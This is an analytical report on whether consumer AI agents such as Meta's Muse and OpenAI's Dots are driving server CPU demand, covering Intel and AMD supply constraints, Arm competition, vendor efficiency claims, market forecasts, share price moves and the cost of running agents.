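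But those figures still wouldn't distinguish a shopper's agent from a programmer's. A cloud company can also buy a processor for general use and run agents on it a month later without telling AMD. Meta and OpenAI have more useful records.

For Muse, the essential figures are how many processor hours its users' machines, including the browser machines, consume each day and how many of those machines are in use at the busiest moment. Meta would also have to say how many servers it assigned to Muse, when it ordered them and how many it already owned, since only new purchases add to AMD's sales. The same figures for Dots would have to exclude the processor time its users previously used in ChatGPT Work.

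Without those records, outsiders could compare customers if AMD disclosed its CPU sales to each large cloud company, excluding the host CPUs in Helios racks. If sales to Meta and to OpenAI's cloud suppliers rose much faster after September than sales to companies without a popular personal agent, that would be some evidence that agents raised sales. It wouldn't be conclusive, because Meta and OpenAI are also expanding their other AI services.

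OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers on December 2, which probably brought in many new users at once and so allows a cleaner test. If OpenAI published its CPU use for the weeks before and after that date, the difference would show how much processing the new users needed. It would take longer to find out whether OpenAI's suppliers bought more EPYC or Xeon chips as a result, since they may have ordered the chips months earlier or may not receive them until 2027.

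## Can AMD and Intel supply the demand, and who competes for it?

Intel can't make enough server CPUs for its customers, and its largest additions to capacity won't start production until the second half of 2027. AMD owns no factories and competes with Nvidia and Apple for manufacturing capacity at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but it is already shipping a new generation of chips. Meta and OpenAI can also run agents on Arm-based CPUs, so growth in Muse and Dots won't necessarily lead to sales for AMD or Intel.

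### Why Intel is short of chips

Martin reports that Tan named three problems on Intel's October call with analysts. One is Intel 3, the manufacturing process used for Granite Rapids, a main line of Xeon 6 processors. Tan wants better yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work, and a shorter cycle time, the time a wafer takes to pass through the factory. If yield rose from 60% to 66%, for example, Intel would get 10% more working chips from the same number of wafers.

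Another is a shortage of substrates, the small boards that connect a chip's silicon to the rest of the server. Xeon 6 processors need an advanced kind because they combine several pieces of silicon, which Intel links with tiny bridges embedded in the substrate. 鲍 reports in *英特尔CEO：CPU仅满足五成需求* ("Intel CEO: only half of CPU demand met") that, in Tan's view, two Japanese and two Taiwanese suppliers dominate the market and want large payments in advance. Better yields at Intel's own factories don't solve this problem, because Intel can't sell a processor without a substrate.

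The third problem is an explosion in October that killed two workers at an Intel factory in Israel and shut the plant down. Tan expects it to reduce fourth-quarter shipments of 10-nanometer server CPUs, which are older than the Xeon 6 line. The explosion happened after the third quarter ended, so it doesn't explain that quarter's shortage.

Intel's newer process, 18A, adds little supply for now. *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Intel is limiting CPU output on 18A until yields reach normal industry levels in early 2027, which leaves part of an Arizona factory idle. In May, Tan said yields were improving by 7% to 8% a month. 鲍's account of Tan's September remarks gives the rate as 7% a year, but the monthly rate fits Intel's early 2027 target much better.

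Early in 2026, Intel got around the shortage by selling chips it had written off. According to Peddie in *If you want to do AI, you need an NPU, right?*, Intel searched its stock for old models and chips that fell short of their specifications, then found customers for them. Intel warned that it might not be able to repeat this in the second quarter.

Intel's sales figures for that quarter show the limits on its supply. It sold only 9% more server processors than a year earlier, according to FactSet, while the average price rose 48%, mostly because customers chose chips with more cores. If the average price also rose 48% in the third quarter, the 78% rise in data center revenue would mean about 20% more chips were sold. AMD expected about two-thirds of its CPU growth to come from selling more chips.

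### The claim that Intel can meet only half of demand

Tan made the remark on September 14 at a conference in Denver held by the software company Splunk. In 鲍's version, Tan said that companies building frontier AI models were urgently seeking high-end CPUs, and that Intel could provide only half of what its customers needed. Chief executives of large technology companies were calling him, and he had to apologize.

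The remark changed as other outlets repeated it. IT之家's *英特尔CEO陈立武称CPU需求旺盛，目前只能满足约50%客户需求* (2026) ("Intel can meet only about 50% of customer demand") quotes him as saying that Intel could serve 50% of its customers, without limiting this to AI companies. Insider Monkey's *Intel (INTC) Can Fill Only Half its CPU Orders* applied the figure to all CPU orders. By October 12, Deutscher's *Intel, Broadcom CEOs flag AI industry challenges at financial event* (2026) was reporting that Intel had "disclosed" capacity for only 50% of orders.

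The claim could mean that half of all customers are served, that each customer gets half of its order, or that the few companies that train the largest models face a shortage. The last reading is the narrowest and seems the most plausible, since those companies are buying at an unusual pace. But the Chinese reports are translations of an informal conversation on stage, so their exact wording can't settle which reading is right.

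Even a precise figure for unfilled orders could overstate demand. A buyer who expects to receive half of an order may ask for twice what it needs, or order from both AMD and Intel and cancel whichever order is due later.

If the broadest version is right, Intel could have sold twice as many server processors in the third quarter. Assuming all of its $7.3 billion in data center revenue came from CPUs, it would have missed another $7.3 billion in sales. The high estimate of $310 million for Muse's chips is about 4% of that. Intel would have been short of chips even if Meta had not launched Muse, which had been out for only six days when Tan spoke.

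### Who gets the chips

The shortage doesn't affect all buyers equally. A senior executive at a US systems integrator, which assembles and installs servers for other businesses, told Martin that he hadn't seen the shortages Intel described. He suspected that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had reserved enough chips for ordinary enterprise customers, whose needs are easy to forecast. He said hyperscalers take everything a supplier has and ask for more.

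His enterprise customers weren't yet building data centers for autonomous agents, but he expected them to move more AI work onto their own servers. That move would require many more CPUs. The short waits Daninger described in July also suggest that some smaller buyers were getting chips fairly quickly. The longer waits in the October 9 digest may apply to different products or larger orders.

Some of Intel's output is already committed. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that one of Nvidia's new AI systems uses two Xeon 6 processors as hosts, and that Google has signed a multiyear agreement for Xeon chips. A company that hosts personal agents has to compete with these buyers for the same processors.

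### New factories and the PC slump

Intel is spending €5 billion to expand Intel 3 production at its campus in Leixlip, Ireland, according to Futurum's *Intel Pours €5 Billion into Ireland to Feed the Xeon Surge*. It is installing equipment in existing cleanrooms, which is faster than constructing a new building. Futurum adds that Intel paid $14.2 billion in April to buy back a 49% stake in another factory on the campus. That gave it full ownership but no additional capacity.

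The most detailed schedule is in an article from the Chinese financial site 金融界, *AI需求推动，英特尔正把部分CPU产能从客户端产品转向数据中心产品* (2026) ("Intel is shifting some CPU capacity from PC to data center products"). The site labels the article as AI-generated from third-party data, so its dates may be unreliable.

| Site | Change | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 24, Ireland | More Intel 3 capacity | Production by the end of 2027 |
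| Oregon | Some 18A capacity converted to Intel 3 | Production in the second half of 2027 |
| Fab 52, Arizona | Better yields on 18A | Early 2027 |

Quartz (2026) only partly supports the Irish date, reporting that Intel aims to spend most of the money by the end of 2027. The Oregon date has no such support. Wafers take months to process, so if Fab 24 starts new production at the end of 2027, customers probably won't receive the chips until 2028.

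Intel can move capacity to servers partly because people are buying fewer PCs. AI data centers have used up so much of the memory chip supply that PC prices have risen sharply. EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026) cites research firms' estimates that global PC shipments fell by between 21% and 22.4%. Intel expects its PC sales to drop 20% from the third quarter to the fourth, and the slump to last at least through the first half of 2027. AMD is planning for the number of PCs sold worldwide to fall by at least 10% in 2027.

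If revenue at Intel's PC division fell 20% from the third quarter's $8.1 billion, the drop would be about $1.6 billion, more than Intel's data center revenue grew between the second and third quarters. But Intel can't turn unsold PC chips into Xeons. The Oregon lines were making Panther Lake, a PC processor on 18A, while Granite Rapids, a Xeon, uses Intel 3, so Intel has to convert the equipment. Tom's Hardware said in March that PC and server chips share much of their design, but some of the silicon isn't useful in a data center.

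The memory shortage can hold back servers too, so a cloud company with plenty of processors may still be unable to host more agents.

Intel sold stock in August to help pay for the expansion. Martin puts the amount at $20 billion and Blackwood at $23 billion. Blackwood's figure is 15% higher, and banks handling such a sale often have an option to buy an extra 15% of the stock.

The expansion is also risky because the shortage may not last. Tom's Hardware describes Leixlip as the workhorse of a process that Intel will eventually move past, and commercial electricity in Ireland can cost twice what Intel pays in Arizona. FactSet notes that owning factories exposes Intel to a greater risk of oversupply. In October, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, predicted two to three more years of AI hardware shortages, according to IT之家's *英特尔CEO陈立武：未来两到三年AI硬件将持续短缺* (2026) ("AI hardware shortages to continue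 for two to three years"). Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told the same conference in Singapore that the chip shortage would ease by 2028 or 2029, Deutscher reports. Both men's companies sell chips and benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because those customers are more willing to sign long contracts.

### AMD's supply and its new chips

AMD designs its processors and pays other companies to make them. TSMC produces the newest generation, Venice, on its 2-nanometer process. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that TSMC took more than 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT之家. Lip-Bu Tan warns that such dependence on one manufacturer is risky, though he would like AMD's peers to use Intel's factories instead.

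Under this arrangement, AMD avoids the problems with Intel 3 but still faces the shortage of parts. An analyst asked Su whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more of the components it needed. Kovar reports that she said AMD was working with its partners to secure wafers, substrates, packaging and memory, and saw a good opportunity to increase supply. She didn't say how large any shortfall was. The October 9 digest described the EPYC 9006 series, the official name for Venice, as sold out.

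AMD began selling Venice chips in the third quarter, and Su called early demand the strongest for any new EPYC generation. The first systems from server makers were due in the fourth quarter. Cloud companies are also installing Venice this year but plan to start renting it out in early 2027. FactSet expects Intel's competing chip, Diamond Rapids, in mid-2027 at the earliest, so AMD has at least several months to win customers that Intel can't supply.

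AMD has also designed a CPU-only rack called Helion (not to be confused with Helios). A Helion rack holds up to 144 Venice processors with nearly 74,000 threads in total. At two threads per machine, one rack could run about 36,900 Muse machines at once, if it had enough memory. Running a machine for each of the 10 million Muse accounts would take about 270 racks, or 27 if one machine in ten were active. According to Su, every major server manufacturer plans to offer Helion. The first racks were due to ship by the end of 2026.

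### Meta's other suppliers

Meta buys many AMD processors but avoids relying on one supplier. When it announced a long-term agreement for up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, it called its strategy a "portfolio-based approach". It also mentioned EPYC CPUs but didn't give a quantity.

Meta's contract with Amazon may be large enough to host Muse several times over. Peddie reports that Meta agreed to spend billions of dollars over several years on tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for AI agents, which means at least 20 million cores. Each Graviton core runs one thread, so a machine with two vCPUs would need two cores, and 20 million cores could run the machines of all 10 million Muse users at once. Meta probably wants much of this capacity for other agents, and Amazon may deliver it over years. Still, Meta signed the contract months before it released Muse and could use Graviton for Muse's growth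 without buying another EPYC chip.

Arm now competes more directly with AMD and Intel. For decades it licensed its designs to other companies, but in March 2026 it introduced its own server CPU, the 136-core AGI CPU, designed with Meta. Arm expects production revenue from the chip to begin in the first quarter of 2027. FactSet reports customer demand of more than $2 billion over two fiscal years and lists OpenAI among the partners. Even if all of that demand turns into sales, the total would be less than half of AMD's server CPU revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

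According to FactSet, OpenAI plans to use Arm's chip as a host for AI processors, while Meta wants it for agents and general computing. Only Meta's use would compete directly with the EPYC chips that run Muse's virtual machines.

Nvidia is further along. By May 2026 it had shipped 2.5 million of its earlier Grace CPUs, all inside GPU systems, and it then began offering the newer Vera as a standalone product. It expects $20 billion in CPU revenue in the fiscal year ending in January 2027. AMD's forecast of $28.5 billion for 2027, after 70% growth, implies about $17 billion for 2026, so Nvidia may already be earning more from CPUs than AMD earns from server CPUs. FactSet doesn't say how much of Nvidia's total comes from Vera chips sold alone, which matters because a host CPU in a GPU rack doesn't replace a server that runs agents' browsers. But Vera is replacing Intel's Xeon as the host CPU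 in Nvidia's largest systems.

Qualcomm plans to follow in the second half of 2028, with Meta as its main customer. FactSet expects at least five companies to be selling server CPUs on the open market by the end of 2028, up from two, and expects the new suppliers to ease the shortage. But more suppliers don't necessarily mean more chips, because Nvidia, like AMD, has TSMC make nearly all of its AI chips. A larger order for Vera can therefore leave less factory capacity for EPYC.

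### Does an agent's virtual machine need x86?

An instruction set is the list of basic commands a CPU can carry out. x86 and Arm chips have different instruction sets, so a program compiled, or translated, into the commands of one won't run directly on the other.

Some software moves easily from x86 to Arm. Programs written in Python or JavaScript run through software that translates them as they go, and that software exists for both kinds of chip. A company that has the source code of a compiled program can usually compile it again for Arm. Problems arise when the company has only the finished x86 program, when the program relies on an old component that nobody has adapted, or when engineers wrote parts of it specifically for x86 chips. An Arm chip can run x86 programs through an emulator, which imitates an x86 chip, but the programs run more slowly.

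A personal agent mostly uses software that already runs on Arm, including Linux, web browsers, Python and the common compilers. Nothing in the 30-day price check requires x86, but some other tasks may. A user might want Muse to run a downloaded program that exists only for x86, and a coding agent has to test software on the kind of chip that will eventually run it.

Moving an existing user to Arm is harder than starting a new user there. A Muse machine can contain x86 programs that the agent installed, and Meta would have to replace them. A machine suspended on an EPYC chip also can't resume directly on a Graviton chip, because its saved memory contains x86 instructions. Meta could avoid most of this trouble by giving Arm machines to new users and keeping existing users on x86.

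In an October press release, Intel said x86 CPUs have "a central role" in agents' work and emphasized the large amount of software already available for them. That software is a good reason to choose x86 for a bank whose agents must use twenty-year-old programs, but a much weaker one for Meta, which controls Muse's software and wrote it recently. Meta's Graviton contract is further evidence that it doesn't consider x86 essential for agents.

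### How AMD estimates agents per watt

AMD claims that its largest Venice chip can run the most agents per watt, per dollar and per rack. According to the footnotes to its announcement of the series, AMD used each chip's thread count as a stand-in for agents rather than running agents. It divided the thread count by the chip's rated power for the per-watt comparison and by its list price for the per-dollar comparison.

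This table compares power using AMD's power figures and the published core counts, with two threads per core for every chip except Arm's.

| Chip | Cores | Threads | Rated power | Threads per watt | Cores per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Venice | 256 | 512 | 400 W | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| AMD EPYC 9965 | 192 | 384 | 500 W | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | 256 | 500 W | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 136 | 300 W | 0.45 | 0.45 |
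| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 176 | 450 W | 0.39 | 0.20 |

AMD's Venice has 2.8 times as many threads per watt as Arm's chip but only 1.4 times as many cores per watt, and two threads on one core don't do twice as much work as one.

The power ratings aren't quite equivalent either. AMD rates Venice by a new measure called default CPU power, but it rates the other chips, including its own older one, by thermal design power, the amount of heat the cooling system has to handle.

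AMD's estimates for whole racks suggest a smaller improvement. For racks limited to 100 kilowatts, AMD calculates that Venice provides 2.08 times as many cores as Vera, and the older EPYC 9965 provides 1.86 times as many. Venice therefore offers only 12% more cores per rack than its predecessor, compared with 67% more per watt in the table. The per-watt comparison leaves out the electricity used by memory, fans and other server components.

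None of these ratios measures how many agents a server can support, and AMD acknowledges that capacity will vary with the workload, memory and software. In its press release, Intel proposes a better standard, the number of agents a rack can run at once while still responding quickly enough. But the figure Intel gives for its own racks is another hardware count, more than 46,000 cores at 133 kilowatts.

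### Market shares

AMD earned at least 37% of the two companies' combined server CPU revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This estimate compares AMD's minimum server CPU revenue, about $4.3 billion, with all $7.3 billion of Intel's data center revenue. AMD's actual share was probably higher because Intel's figure includes other products.

AMD's share of units is probably lower than its share of revenue if its chips cost more on average. Neither company gives the number of server CPUs sold in its results, so the table shows how many CPUs the same revenue would represent at different prices.

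| AMD's average price compared with Intel's | AMD's share of chips sold by the two companies |
|---|---|
| The same | 37% |
| 25% higher | 32% |
| 50% higher | 28% |

These shares leave out Arm-based chips, including those that Amazon, Microsoft and Google design for their own data centers. FactSet cites research estimates that Arm has less than 25% of the data center CPU market. Arm's management estimates that its share of the CPUs deployed by hyperscalers rose from about 15% in 2024 to about 50% in 2025. Arm has an interest in a high figure, and FactSet doesn't explain how the company counted. But if the estimate is roughly right, Arm is strongest among the large cloud companies that are most likely to host personal agents, and AMD and Intel could lose much of that business even as the number of agents grows.

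## What do investors and forecasters expect, and on what evidence?

Investors and forecasters expect server CPU sales to grow several times over by 2030, mostly because of AI agents. There is good evidence that the market is growing, but much less for how large it will get. In November 2025, AMD forecast that the market would reach about $60 billion, and in July 2026 it raised its forecast for the same year to $220 billion. None of the forecasts discussed here separates personal agents from those that work for companies.

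### The rally of September 21

On September 21, 2026, 13 days after Meta launched Muse, Arm's shares rose about 17%, Intel's 12% and AMD's 10%, and AMD's market value passed $1 trillion. The argument for buying these shares because of Muse was that Meta gives every user a computer in the cloud, so a popular agent would need many CPUs.

The sizes of the gains don't fit that case very well. Every published probe of Muse found an AMD chip, yet AMD gained the least of the three. Arm gained the most, although it doesn't expect production revenue from its own server CPU until 2027. This may be partly because few Arm shares are available to trade. FactSet notes that investors other than the Japanese group SoftBank own only 10% to 13% of the company, which exaggerates price moves in both directions.

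Investors also had reasons to buy that didn't involve Muse. Intel's chief executive had said a week earlier that the company could meet only half of its customers' demand. FactSet attributes Intel's gains earlier in the year partly to government support and hopes for its contract manufacturing business. According to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026), demand for CPUs to run agents also helped Intel's shares nearly quadruple between January and late June. The shares reached their highest close, $140.94, on June 22, which was 11 weeks before Muse launched.

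AMD's 10% rise to $1 trillion added about $90 billion to its market value that day. At the $10,000 a chip assumed earlier, the CPUs needed to keep 10 million Muse machines running would cost about $780 million. Share prices depend on many years of profits, but even 100 such orders would bring AMD less revenue than it gained in market value that day. Anyone who bought AMD because of Muse was betting on far more users, or much busier agents, than Muse had in September.

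### How far Intel fell

Intel's shares fell 28.6% on October 30, the day after it reported third-quarter results, to close at $65.76, from the previous day's close of $92.07.

Other figures for Intel's fall come from different times. The 20% that EconoTimes reported, citing CNBC, was the drop in after-hours trading on October 29. A price quote beside StockStory's *Why Intel (INTC) stock is trading lower today* (2026) shows a fall of 30.79%, to $63.72, below the closing price. ServerNews' *Акции Intel обрушились более чем на 30 %* (2026) ("Intel shares crash by more than 30%") came out seven minutes before the market closed. The Korea Daily's *Intel Stock Crash* (2026) gives the closing figure as 28.58%, but its headline wrongly calls it a "52-year low". The day was Intel's worst since 1974, but the shares were still about 78% higher than at the start of the year.

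Intel's stock fell mainly because of its fourth-quarter forecast. Intel expected revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, while analysts had expected about $17.1 billion, roughly $1.6 billion above the midpoint. Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, told Reuters that the explosion at its Israeli factory could cost about $300 million of revenue in the quarter. Weak PC demand probably explains most of the remaining gap. MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026) reports that Intel blamed it for the forecast.

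Intel lost more than a quarter of its market value just after reporting its strongest data center growth in 15 years, so the fall in its share price did not reflect a collapse in demand for server CPUs.

The fall also came during a broader retreat from AI shares. Intel had lost about 23% in October before it reported its results, based on figures in Dow Jones' *Intel Down Over 28%, on Track for Record Percent Decrease* (2026). On October 22, a drop in AI stocks helped pull the Nasdaq index down 2.6%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). A week later, Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever after its spending on AI infrastructure pushed its free cash flow to negative $9.07 billion.

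AMD's shares fell 10.9% the same day Intel's fell, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls Another 747 Points as Intel Is Way Outside*. AMD hadn't reported its own results yet.

### Why AMD rose

AMD reported on November 3, and its shares rose about 8% in after-hours trading, though the gain varied during the evening. 每日经济新闻's *AMD美股盘后一度涨超14%* (2026) ("AMD briefly up more than 14% after hours") reported the shares at $555 within about 90 minutes of the close. Later that evening, MarketWatch's *Here's why AMD's stock is rising* (2026) put the gain at more than 7%. The next day, the headline of dpa-AFX's *KI-Boom heizt AMD-Wachstum weiter an* (2026) ("AI boom further fuels AMD's growth") said the shares were falling.

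AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $17 billion, above analysts' estimate of $16.3 billion, and growth of 80% in 2027. But MarketWatch reports that investors were also pleased by AMD's projection that GPU revenue could overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter, so the rise in its share price partly reflected expectations for GPUs.

The shares then fell 8.45% in one day in mid-November, to $535.83. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Hardware Stocks Sold Off Hard on November 13, 2026* (2026) attributes the drop to changing views of AI spending rather than news about particular companies, since shares of server and optical equipment makers also fell.

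### What share prices can show

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect a company to earn over many years. When shares in AMD, Arm and Intel all rise on the same day, investors have probably become more optimistic about CPUs. Some of them study the industry closely, so their opinion has some value. But it's a forecast, and it depends on chip prices, the company's costs and its other products as well as the number of chips it will sell.

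Share prices could be better evidence of what investors expect from personal agents on days when the only relevant news is about those agents. If shares in AMD and Intel, but not in other chip companies, had risen on December 2, when OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers, that would suggest investors expected Dots to need more CPUs. It wouldn't show that OpenAI's suppliers had ordered any.

Share prices can also affect the supply of chips. Intel sold at least $20 billion of stock in August to help pay for new capacity. A company with a higher share price can raise the same amount by selling fewer shares, so optimism about agents can help fund factories to make chips for them, even if it later proves excessive.

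### AMD's three forecasts

AMD forecasts the total addressable market, which is the yearly revenue available to all suppliers. *AMD, Nvidia, Arm, Intel* (Kindig, 2026) includes the first two of its forecasts for 2030. Kindig founded an investment research firm that had recommended AMD's shares. The third forecast is in AMD's slides from July, which put the 2025 market at about $26 billion.

| Date of forecast | Market in 2030 | Yearly growth, according to AMD | Yearly growth needed from $26 billion |
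|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $60 billion | 18% | 18% |
| May 2026 | More than $120 billion | 35% | 36% |
| July 2026 | About $220 billion | More than 50% | 53% |

The last column comes from dividing the 2030 figure by $26 billion, taking the fifth root and subtracting one. For July, 220 divided by 26 is about 8.5, and its fifth root is 1.53.

AMD's arithmetic is right each time, but growth of 53% a year is extraordinary for a market that, according to Kindig, used to grow by single-digit percentages. At a steady 53% a year, sales would reach about $144 billion in 2029 and rise by another $76 billion in 2030, an increase nearly three times the size of the whole 2025 market.

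The slides give several reasons to expect growth, including a 158-fold increase in monthly token use over two years. But they omit how many agents AMD expects, how much processor time each would use and what a CPU would cost. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell which assumption added $100 billion between May and July.

This year's sales support part of AMD's optimism. At a steady growth rate, the market would reach about $40 billion in 2026. AMD's guidance implies about $17 billion of server CPU revenue, Nvidia expects nearly $20 billion from CPUs, and Intel's data center business took in $13.6 billion in the second and third quarters alone. These figures add up to more than $50 billion, although Intel's includes other products and AMD may not count all of Nvidia's CPUs as part of the market.

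Higher prices could account for some of the growth, because a forecast in dollars can rise even if expected chip sales don't. According to Kindig, Reuters reported in late May that Intel and AMD had raised prices by 10% to 35% in a quarter. If all server CPUs cost 35% more in 2030 than they did before the increases, a $220 billion market would be worth $163 billion at the old prices.

### How much of the market would be agents?

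AMD's July chart divides the market into general-purpose CPUs, AI host CPUs and agentic CPUs, but gives no dollar figure for each. If agentic CPUs make up more than half of the market, as AMD expects, they would be worth more than $110 billion.

Citi divides the market in the same way and does give figures, which Kindig reports.

| Type of CPU | Sales in 2030 | Yearly growth from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
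| General-purpose | $50.9 billion | 20% |
| AI host | $21.1 billion | 21% |
| Agentic | $59.4 billion | 185% |

Growth of 185% a year for five years multiplies sales by 188, so Citi's forecast implies that agentic CPU sales were only about $300 million in 2025. A forecast that starts from such a small number is very sensitive to the growth rate. At 150% a year, sales would reach about $31 billion in 2030, roughly half of Citi's figure.

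Agents would also have to run a great many errands to use $110 billion worth of processors. FactSet gives list prices of $13,000 to $14,000 for AMD's and Intel's flagship CPUs. At $14,000 each, $110 billion would buy about 7.9 million chips. If each chip could run 256 Muse-sized machines, as AMD's largest Venice chip can with one thread per vCPU, that year's purchases could run about 2 billion of these machines at once. AMD's forecast makes more sense if it assumes heavier work, such as writing and testing software, or many agents working in parallel for each user.

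### What the banks expect

The banks' forecasts in Kindig's article are from June or earlier, before AMD raised its forecast to $220 billion. The table compares the banks' forecasts with those of two companies that sell CPUs.

| Forecaster | Starting figure | Market in 2030 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | $43 billion in 2026 | $125 billion | 31% |
| Citi | $29.3 billion in 2025 | $132 billion | 35% |
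| UBS | $31 billion in 2025 | $170 billion | 41% |
| Arm | $24 billion, its current estimate | More than $100 billion | 33% |
| AMD, July | $26 billion in 2025 | About $220 billion | 53% |

Arm's forecast is for its fiscal year 2031, roughly calendar 2030. AMD's forecast is 29% higher than the highest bank forecast and 76% higher than the lowest. The banks may have raised their forecasts since. Bank of America had already raised its from $110 billion to $125 billion by June.

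The three banks don't sell processors, which makes them more independent than AMD or Arm. But bank analysts usually start from what chipmakers tell them about orders and plans, so their agreement with AMD's May forecast isn't strong confirmation of it.

UBS expects revenue from CPUs for AI to grow about 18-fold, from $7 billion to $125 billion, and their average price to rise 56%. About 11 times as many chips would then be sold. Kindig gives the revenue growth rate as 88% a year, but that increase over five years works out to about 78% a year.

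AMD aims to win more than half of the market by 2030. Half of the market would be worth $110 billion in AMD's forecast but $66 billion in Citi's. Even if AMD meets its goal, the value of its shares therefore depends heavily on which forecast is closer.

### CPU-to-GPU ratios

The closest match to the October digests' forecast of about one CPU per GPU comes from the market research firm TrendForce, which Kindig cites, though reports often connect the forecast with AMD. TrendForce estimates that AI data centers now have one CPU for every four to eight GPUs. For agentic AI, it expects one for every one to two GPUs. FactSet's forecast for host CPUs ends in that range too, but FactSet gives no source for it.

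TrendForce's future range is a forecast. To explain why the CPU-to-GPU ratio should rise, Kindig cites the 88% maximum from the study by Raj and colleagues, but the ratio can't be calculated from that study.

#### Chips and cores

AMD's and Nvidia's newest AI racks show how much it matters whether one counts CPUs or cores. AMD's Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 each have 72 GPUs. Helios has about 4,600 CPU cores, which would mean 18 CPUs if each has 256 cores, the most that Venice offers.

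| Rack | CPUs | CPUs per GPU | CPU cores per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Helios | 18 | One for every four | 64 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 36 | One for every two | 44 |

A customer who switched from AMD's rack to Nvidia's would double the number of CPUs per GPU but buy fewer cores, because AMD's rack has 45% more cores than Nvidia's.

Arm avoids this problem by counting cores per gigawatt of data center power. Its chief executive, Rene Haas, expects agents to raise the number from about 30 million to 120 million, and has said that even 120 million is probably too low. If each GPU, including its share of the rest of the data center, uses 2 kilowatts, a gigawatt supports 500,000 GPUs, and Haas's figures mean 60 cores per GPU now and 240 later. Sixty is close to the number of cores per GPU in the two racks, and 240 is slightly fewer than one of AMD's largest Venice chips has. On these assumptions,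 Arm's forecast implies about the same change as the one-to-one ratio.

Haas also said that CPU cores will probably outnumber GPU cores. He was probably counting larger units than the small cores that Nvidia advertises, because outnumbering those would take more than 16,000 CPU cores for every H100, which is hard to imagine. AMD's slides, for example, list 18,000 GPU "compute units" in a Helios rack, or 250 per GPU.

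#### Four to 40 CPUs per GPU

Some analysts reportedly expect four to 40 CPUs per GPU, but it is unclear where this range comes from or whether it counts chips or cores. It would mean growth if it counts chips but a decline if it counts cores, because the AMD and Nvidia racks already have more than 40 cores per GPU.

The lower end is possible if a company installs racks that contain only CPUs. Nvidia sells one with 256 Vera CPUs. Adding it to a Vera Rubin NVL72 would give 292 CPUs for 72 GPUs, or about four CPUs per GPU. Reaching 40 per GPU would take about 11 CPU racks for every GPU rack. That might suit a company whose agents do little except run ordinary software, but it isn't a plausible average for AI data centers.

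The agent tests described earlier gave results far below this range. The rough calculation for Claude Code gave 1.3 cores per GPU. Other agents would need more, but even the lower end of the range is four Vera chips, or 352 cores, per GPU.

#### The ratio in dollars

In its July slides, AMD also forecasts that the market for GPUs and other AI accelerators will grow from about $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030. For every $100 customers spent on accelerators in 2025, they spent about $13 on data center CPUs, and AMD's forecast implies that this will rise to about $16 in 2030.

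The shift within AI data centers would be larger than this suggests, because most CPUs sold in 2025 went into ordinary servers. Still, AMD expects spending on accelerators to grow sevenfold over the same five years, so most of the CPU growth it forecasts would happen even if customers kept splitting their spending between CPUs and accelerators as they did in 2025.

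## Will personal agents stay affordable enough to spread?

Personal agents became cheaper to run during the autumn of 2026, and the cheapest plan with Dots fell from $100 a month to $20. Lower costs could attract more users and so raise demand for CPUs. But some shops turn agents away, many people stop using them within weeks, and a company can keep its savings instead of spending them on more processing.

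### The doubts in early November

On November 1, a user of Grok Bot, the personal agent SpaceX introduced in August, asked Elon Musk to reset a usage allowance that had run out four days early. Musk replied on X that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue" (Osmonbekov, *Grok Bot is growing fast*, 2026). Some users had already complained about lower limits, accusing the company of taking away what they had paid for, according to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026).

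The next evening, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters that Dots were "on the compute heavy side". The cheapest individual plan with Dots still cost $100 a month. In *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*, Forlini (2026) cited both remarks and asked whether personal agents were "dead on arrival".

Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, twice as many as in September, so Musk wasn't complaining about a lack of customers. He had told analysts that people were using it more each week, and with a flat subscription, heavier use raises the company's costs without raising its revenue.

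SpaceX also rents data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Musk said customers were renewing such contracts at higher prices. SpaceX can't rent out the servers that run Grok Bot, so rising rents make a cheap subscription less attractive to offer even if the agent uses no more computing.

Meta has the same problem with Muse, which is mostly free. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in October that Muse was costly to run and that Meta expected to make its computing ten times as efficient within a year, Osmonbekov reports. Zuckerberg hopes for large profits within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026) ("Muse ignites a new AI growth story"). He also expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's other apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*).

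Meta can pay for Muse out of its advertising business. OpenAI depends more on investors, who have become harder to persuade. *Will compute curtail the personal AI agent push?* (Nusca, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's latest funding round had raised $11 billion of a planned $30 billion.

### What a month of computing might cost

"Compute-heavy" could refer to the model, which runs mostly on GPUs, or to the user's cloud computer, which runs on CPUs. A rough example shows how the cost could divide between them. It uses these assumptions:

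- A vCPU rents for 5 cents an hour, including memory. Chung and colleagues' estimate that 16 more vCPUs would add 1.5% to the price of a $55.04-an-hour server implies about this rate.
- An H100 GPU rents for $6.88 an hour, which is one-eighth of the price of that server.
- Fifteen agents share two GPUs, as in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, so an hour of model use costs each agent about 92 cents.
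- The agent uses the model for one hour a day, or 30 hours a month.

| Cloud machine | Cost of machine | Cost of model | Machine's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vCPUs, running all month | $72 | $28 | 72% |
| Two vCPUs, running one hour a day | $3 | $28 | 10% |
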